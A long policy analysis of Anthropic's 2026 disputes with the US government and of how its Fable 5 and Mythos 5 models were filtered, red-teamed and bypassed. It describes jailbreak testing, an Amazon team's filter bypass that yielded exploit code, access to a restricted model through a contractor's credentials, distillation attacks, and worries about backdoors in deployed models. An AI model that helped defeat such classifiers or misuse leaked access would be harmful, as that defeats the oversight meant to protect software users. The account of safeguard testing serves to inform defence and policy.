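In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

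Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

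Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

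Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. In it, Michael warned that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He called the model a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations, and later explained that he meant an offer under which the Pentagon could call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits.

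The penalty was potentially far larger than the value of the Pentagon work. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### The rulings

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), so Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The table shows the main rulings.

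| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | § 3252 | Blocked the designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | § 4713 | Left the designation in force while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | § 3252 | Ruled the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | § 4713 | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

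In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon's own instructions had described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile groups.

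Lin relied heavily on how little control Anthropic had. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. The government's behaviour also weakened its case. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

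The appeals court deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth's job included balancing the risks of a new technology and that he had not exceeded his authority. The majority found ample support for the conclusion that continuing to build Claude into military systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

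The rulings don't formally contradict each other, because each concerned a different law. In practice the appeals ruling matters more for now, since it leaves one of the two designations in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

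The dispute may end politically before the courts settle it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. He said this days after his administration had used export controls to restrict the company's newest models. The Pentagon still defended the designation in court that summer.

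### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The government's basic argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. The concern is reasonable, because "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries and a commander can't wait during an operation while a company decides whether to grant an exception.

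But the government could have avoided that problem by buying a different model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals court, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic had no veto over the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could leave. Leaving takes time once a model is part of military systems, as the six-month phase-out shows. That delay is a reason to settle the terms before buying, but it doesn't justify telling defence contractors to stop all business with the company.

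Michael's warning about hidden influence deserves more weight. Anthropic couldn't change a deployed model, but it had trained that model and would train the next one. Testing might miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Every AI supplier poses that risk, however, and a company that openly refuses two uses isn't obviously more likely to sabotage its product than one that accepts every clause. The appeals court's ruling could even discourage suppliers from stating their objections.

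The dispute also shows why use limits are hard to enforce on a military customer. To make sure nobody used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have needed to read prompts or block requests. The Pentagon could hardly give an outside company that access to classified work, and the ability to block requests in wartime is close to what Michael's memo warned about. But a monitor inside Claude Gov was already scoring prompts for risk, so an inspector with security clearance could have reviewed its records without giving Anthropic any access. The inspector would have to be independent of both Anthropic and the units using the model.

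## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model sold for two sets of uses

Anthropic can filter requests to its public models, although it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude. In June 2026 it used filters to sell its most capable model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had filters on requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model. A small group of vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking filters lifted.

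Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model and cost the same. A merchant selling one corn crop under two sets of rules would need separate bins and trucks, but Anthropic only has to set which filters apply to each customer.

Anthropic had reason to want two versions. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In April Anthropic limited access to that model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted to release such models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Shortly before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* still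 called building strong and precise enough safeguards "a major challenge".

### From request to fallback

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in a shop's payment software. A safety classifier checks both the request and the model's output during the exchange. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts such requests by how dangerous they look. Searching for security holes counts as ambiguous, since defenders and attackers both do it. Building a chain of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, counts as harmful. At launch, the classifier blocked both kinds of request.

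When the classifier flags the programmer's request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable 5, and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic set up the same fallback for biology, chemistry and suspected distillation. A defender who sent the same request to Mythos 5 would get the full model's answer.

The classifier therefore limits uses of the public product by subject more than by purpose. It can't detect whether the programmer works for the shop, so anyone who asks about a restricted subject gets the weaker model. Anthropic deals with purpose separately, by limiting the defenders' product to people it has vetted, whose work gives them a good reason to ask.

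Falling back to Opus 4.8 is more useful to an honest customer than a refusal, but it also gives a dishonest one some help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That seems too strong, because Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, about half of Mythos 5's 78%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

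Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. The company keeps traffic for 30 days and searches it for patterns of misuse. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, warned business customers that the 30-day rule overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester also pointed out that customers now depend on a filter they don't run. Anthropic decides what counts as an acceptable risk for security teams around the world, with no real public oversight.

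Anthropic has since eased that rule and plans to let business customers store the data themselves. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the customer's own staff would then do any human review by default. That should work well against an outsider who has hijacked an employee's account, but it's a weaker check on a customer that is itself breaking the rules.

### What the tests measured

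Most of the evidence on the filters comes from Anthropic. Its early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers rarely triggered the filters. But that figure doesn't measure how many of the flagged requests were dangerous or how many dangerous requests got through.

In other tests, which used openly dangerous requests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers switched on, although the testers didn't disguise what they were doing. An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. A serious attacker would use unpublished techniques and spread the work over many messages. Anthropic tested the use of many messages with an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start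 again whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but the tasks were mostly simple.

The hardest test was for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and found none. Ten criminals working full-time could put in 1,000 hours in under three weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window.

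Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can spot attackers before they succeed. The institute's partial result is therefore the most informative of the tests, because it shows how far skilled people got in a short time. But in September Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. Two other outside organisations tested the filters on the new public version, and the security company Gray Swan supplied automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical bypass.

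### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it works much like the 660-foot strip around a StarLink field, where ordinary corn came under the same restrictions as StarLink. A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also makes minor bypasses less harmful, since someone who gets slightly past the filter is still likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

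The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. It had concluded that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere, and that they could easily disguise the work as medicine. Weapons work and medical research can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

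In one of its own tests, Anthropic asked several AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without any specific training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so a gene-therapy researcher using Fable 5 was likely to miss out on it and get Opus 4.8 instead.

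Anthropic chose to release the model early rather than hold all of it back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Programmers and office workers therefore got the new model sooner, while biologists had to wait. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

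### The limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a restriction that applied without notice. According to its system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, the model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still handle these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

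AI researchers objected within hours of the launch on 9 June. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating AI companies instead of models, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's research. In Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company be barred from using its top model for AI research while everyone else remained free to do so.

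Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifier.

One argument for keeping the limit secret was that rule-breakers who see a notice know straight away which requests trigger the filter, and can reword them until they get through. British and Irish officials put hidden markers in fuel for a similar reason. Those markers don't harm drivers who buy the right fuel, but a researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake would get a bad answer, believe it and perhaps build on it. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from reporting mistakes, and Anthropic relied on user feedback to correct its other filters.

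### The April leak through a vendor

Outsiders gained access to the restricted version before Fable 5 existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and that same day it was being used by a small group from a private Discord channel where members swapped information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic named its other models and from details in a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training company.

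The group kept using the model regularly for two weeks. Bloomberg made this public on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the problem had spread beyond them. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

The outsiders reportedly didn't use Mythos Preview for hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they said they were motivated by curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If SiliconANGLE's account is right, the monitoring may have discouraged the worst use. But monitoring for attacks is poorly suited to finding unauthorised users who do ordinary work, and someone planning an attack could also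 have done only ordinary work until the last moment.

Anthropic had about 50 organisations on its list, far fewer customers to watch than Aventis had growers. People outside the list still got access through a contractor on the first day. By June, Anthropic had added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The longer list gives more defenders the tool, but it also increases the number of employees and suppliers who might share a login.

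### The Amazon bypass

Fable 5's filters had their first serious public failure within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude, found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic took both versions offline until the government lifted the controls.

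Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. It tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several found them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had used the bypass to do routine defensive work that the filter blocked only because of the safety margin.

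That is a good argument that the bypass could do little extra harm, because a criminal who can get the same result from a weaker model gains little from Fable 5. It doesn't show that the filter worked, because Anthropic meant to block the request. Anthropic also made the comparison itself, and only for the flaws in the report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center agreed that both were extremely strong.

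Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But stored traffic includes a record of repeated failures, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Honest programmers were inconvenienced again, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

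In September Anthropic loosened the rule. Fable 5.1 lets anyone use it to look for software vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got the model to do in June. It still reroutes requests to write exploits, to break into systems as a test of their security, or to search for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. The change supports Anthropic's claim that the June bypass was minor. It also shows that the seller can quickly change which uses this kind of limit covers, which a seed company could not do for corn already planted.

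The table tracks the public version's filters through the year. Most of the figures are Anthropic's. The November figure comes from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec adds that Anthropic considers the newest safeguards as strong as the previous ones.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad filters | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
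| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new hacking classifier | Blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases; flags more harmless coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer interventions by the hacking filters per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than with Fable 5's previous filters |
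| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

A filter can block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because it permits more, and the September figure reflects both. These numbers show that honest users are better off, but none of them measures how many harmful requests get through.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Much like a permitted level for traces of a restricted crop, the scale would let companies and governments treat a minor bypass as minor, instead of responding to every one as though the limit were zero. But scoring a bypass is harder than measuring a protein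 in corn, and the scale would be used to judge the products of the companies drafting it.

### Copying and resale

Distillation is harder to contain than a bypass because the copied model has none of the original's filters and its owner can release it to anyone. Anthropic said in June that it had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and use them to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It therefore added distillation to the subjects that trigger a fallback in Fable 5.

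The scale of distillation makes it hard to detect. Anthropic describes it as often industrial, with thousands of fake accounts. Each account can send a modest number of ordinary-looking questions, so the operation is recognizable only from the pattern across accounts. The announcements of Fable 5 and 5.1 don't give the number of exchanges the copiers collected, so readers can't tell from them what share the classifier stops.

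Fable 5.1 blocked one publicly documented technique for extracting the model's reasoning. To avoid disrupting existing customers, the block at first applied only to API accounts created after the launch, so someone copying the model through older accounts could still use the technique. Anthropic planned to extend the block to all accounts in later models.

Resale creates a similar weakness. Anthropic limits its customers to the countries it supports, but a reseller with an account in a permitted country can pass along requests from people elsewhere under its own name. In June, the government told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Checking where a customer is may be easier than checking nationality, but neither check identifies a reseller's own customers.

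To comply with a European code of practice, Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026. Regulators, police, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use a tool that estimates how likely it is that Claude helped write a text. The watermark is closer to StarLink's protein than to red dye. It can show where a text came from, but it doesn't identify who asked for it, and most people can't detect it.

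### Vetted access by December 2026

Vetted defenders can now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October. All three include Mythos 5.1 and later models, along with cheaper models whose filters are looser than those in the public versions. A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), sets out who qualifies. Defense Access covers monitoring, responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. Members of Project Glasswing move to the third tier, Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require stricter identity and security checks.

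The tiers match access to the job more closely than the original list did. Somebody who analyses malicious software doesn't need a model that will help break into a network, so the lowest tier doesn't have to provide one. But the tiers still depend on what applicants say about their work, and a security tester can use the same skills on a client's network or on one they have no permission to test.

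Members of Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. This should make access harder to steal or share, because anyone who copies an API key can use it. A member could still enter requests for a friend.

Biologists have a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It lifts the filters on professional life-science work and leaves the hacking filters on. That sensibly limits the damage if the programme admits a dishonest biologist, who still gets no help with hacking.

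Anthropic also sells some of the restricted ability inside a narrower product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Mythos has since August powered Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers can use Mythos for defense this way without open-ended access to the model. This comes closer than the tiers to limiting use, because the software performs one kind of task for every user. But a list of flaws in somebody else's code is still useful to an attacker.

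OpenAI reached a similar arrangement earlier. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described OpenAI's trusted-access programme as already running, while Anthropic's wider one was still pending. OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. By November its range included GPT-6 Cyber, which appears beside Mythos in a benchmark table on Anthropic's website. Both companies had concluded that they couldn't tell defence from attack by reading requests and had to judge the person asking.

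That gives two companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios points out that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm that fails vetting, or waits months for an answer, may lose work to a rival that passed. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, so foreign defenders could not use it, whatever their intentions.

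Anthropic kept the two-version design when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with different filters. But its cheaper models are gaining the restricted abilities. In the benchmark table on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scores 67.6% on a test of hacking skill, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could get, scores 61.7%. In June, Anthropic used a model of the Opus class as the safe fallback. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 now also have filters that block most security work, so a limit that began with one exceptional model covers much of the company's public range.

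## US government approval of named users in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. In June, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. By the end of that month, US officials were approving who could use the strongest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From a voluntary review to a compulsory order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A developer that joins can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted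 partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order states that its section on model releases doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's filters. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

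Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions.

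The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials acted as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to a summary of his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic called the bypass narrow and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

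### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use both models. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer that night because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios. But the June order also covered foreigners inside the United States, except lawful permanent residents. To obey it and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status, which it could not learn from an internet address or a payment card.

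Business customers made the problem harder because one company's access key may serve all its staff and perhaps its customers too. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, had employees in Canada. Anthropic would have had to ask every business customer to check everyone using its key, and then trust the answers.

More time would have helped, but probably not enough. Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so that it could ask users for government identification in some circumstances. In *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Gizmodo considered these checks unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. Checking hundreds of millions of passports would be slow and intrusive, and people could still share logins. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers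 and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

A limit that the seller can't check in real time becomes a ban for everyone if the penalty for a mistake is severe enough. Anthropic couldn't make that check and faced possible criminal penalties, so its only safe choice was to supply nobody. Grain elevators couldn't tell StarLink from other corn either, but they didn't face a comparable threat, so they kept buying corn, and StarLink ended up in uses it wasn't approved for.

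Commerce's next letter, on 26 June, replaced the nationality check with a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic could apply without knowing anyone's citizenship. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline because no one could draw up a comparable list for a product meant for the general public.

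Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

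### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. These letters take effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

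The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, is unacceptable. The second ground concerns a specific use and specific users, but Commerce also relied on it to restrict a Canadian law office.

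A company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Neither definition settles whether answering a prompt is an export, because a hosted model's user receives only answers, not the weights.

Commerce had previously treated this kind of access as outside its rules. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

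Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position partly plausible. Model weights fit the definition of technology well, but a control on weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign staff and to hardly any customers. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers count as technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.

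*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't specify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. The essay also says Commerce might cite distillation to argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. But the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By that reasoning, the possibility of slowly copying a model through distillation doesn't make access an export.

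The comparison is imperfect because distillation has worked well enough that Anthropic built filters against it. But the government's case still looks weak for ordinary customers, most of whom aren't copying anything.

Commerce's procedure is also open to challenge. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that is-informed letters don't need the same sign-off as licences. That explains the use of a letter, but it doesn't clearly answer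 the members' question about emerging-technology controls.

Legion sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded both export control law and the president's emergency economic powers. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable.

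The company dropped the suit once it regained access, so no judge ruled on the arguments. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could repeat its legal claim, and a company that quickly regained access would again have little reason to keep suing.

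### OpenAI's first 20 customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says it limited the launch at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had gone further and approved around 20 companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. Sharing the names alone would have left OpenAI in control of the list.

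OpenAI hadn't received an export control letter, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the government. OpenAI said its flagship GPT-5.6 model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark. The company also said this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but was the best route to a wider release.

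OpenAI also used the preview to test whether its filters stopped misuse without disrupting legitimate work. When a classifier flags a possible serious violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Temporarily limiting users can help a company improve its limits on uses before public release, although the 20 chosen partners were unlikely to misuse the model as criminals would.

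The government cleared a broad launch by 7 July, and OpenAI set it for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the first customers.

The table compares the June measures.

| Date | Measure | Limit on users | Limit on uses | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order (voluntary) | Developer and officials choose early partners together | None | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model |
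| 12 June | First Commerce letter | No foreign person without a licence; in practice, nobody | None | Immediate, until further notice |
| 26 June | Second Commerce letter | Listed organisations may use Mythos 5 | None | Commerce may change the list at any time |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 companies | None from the government | General release 13 days later |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of controls | No export limit | None | Commerce may reimpose controls |

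Through these measures, the government controlled who got access to a model and when, but none of them restricted what customers could do with it. Although the government was worried about hacking, it left limits on that to the companies' filters and terms.

### The unpublished framework

Government influence over the user lists continued after the export controls ended. When Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of approved American organisations and was still working with officials on who else could have it. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak,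 needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House denied requiring approval and said participation was voluntary.

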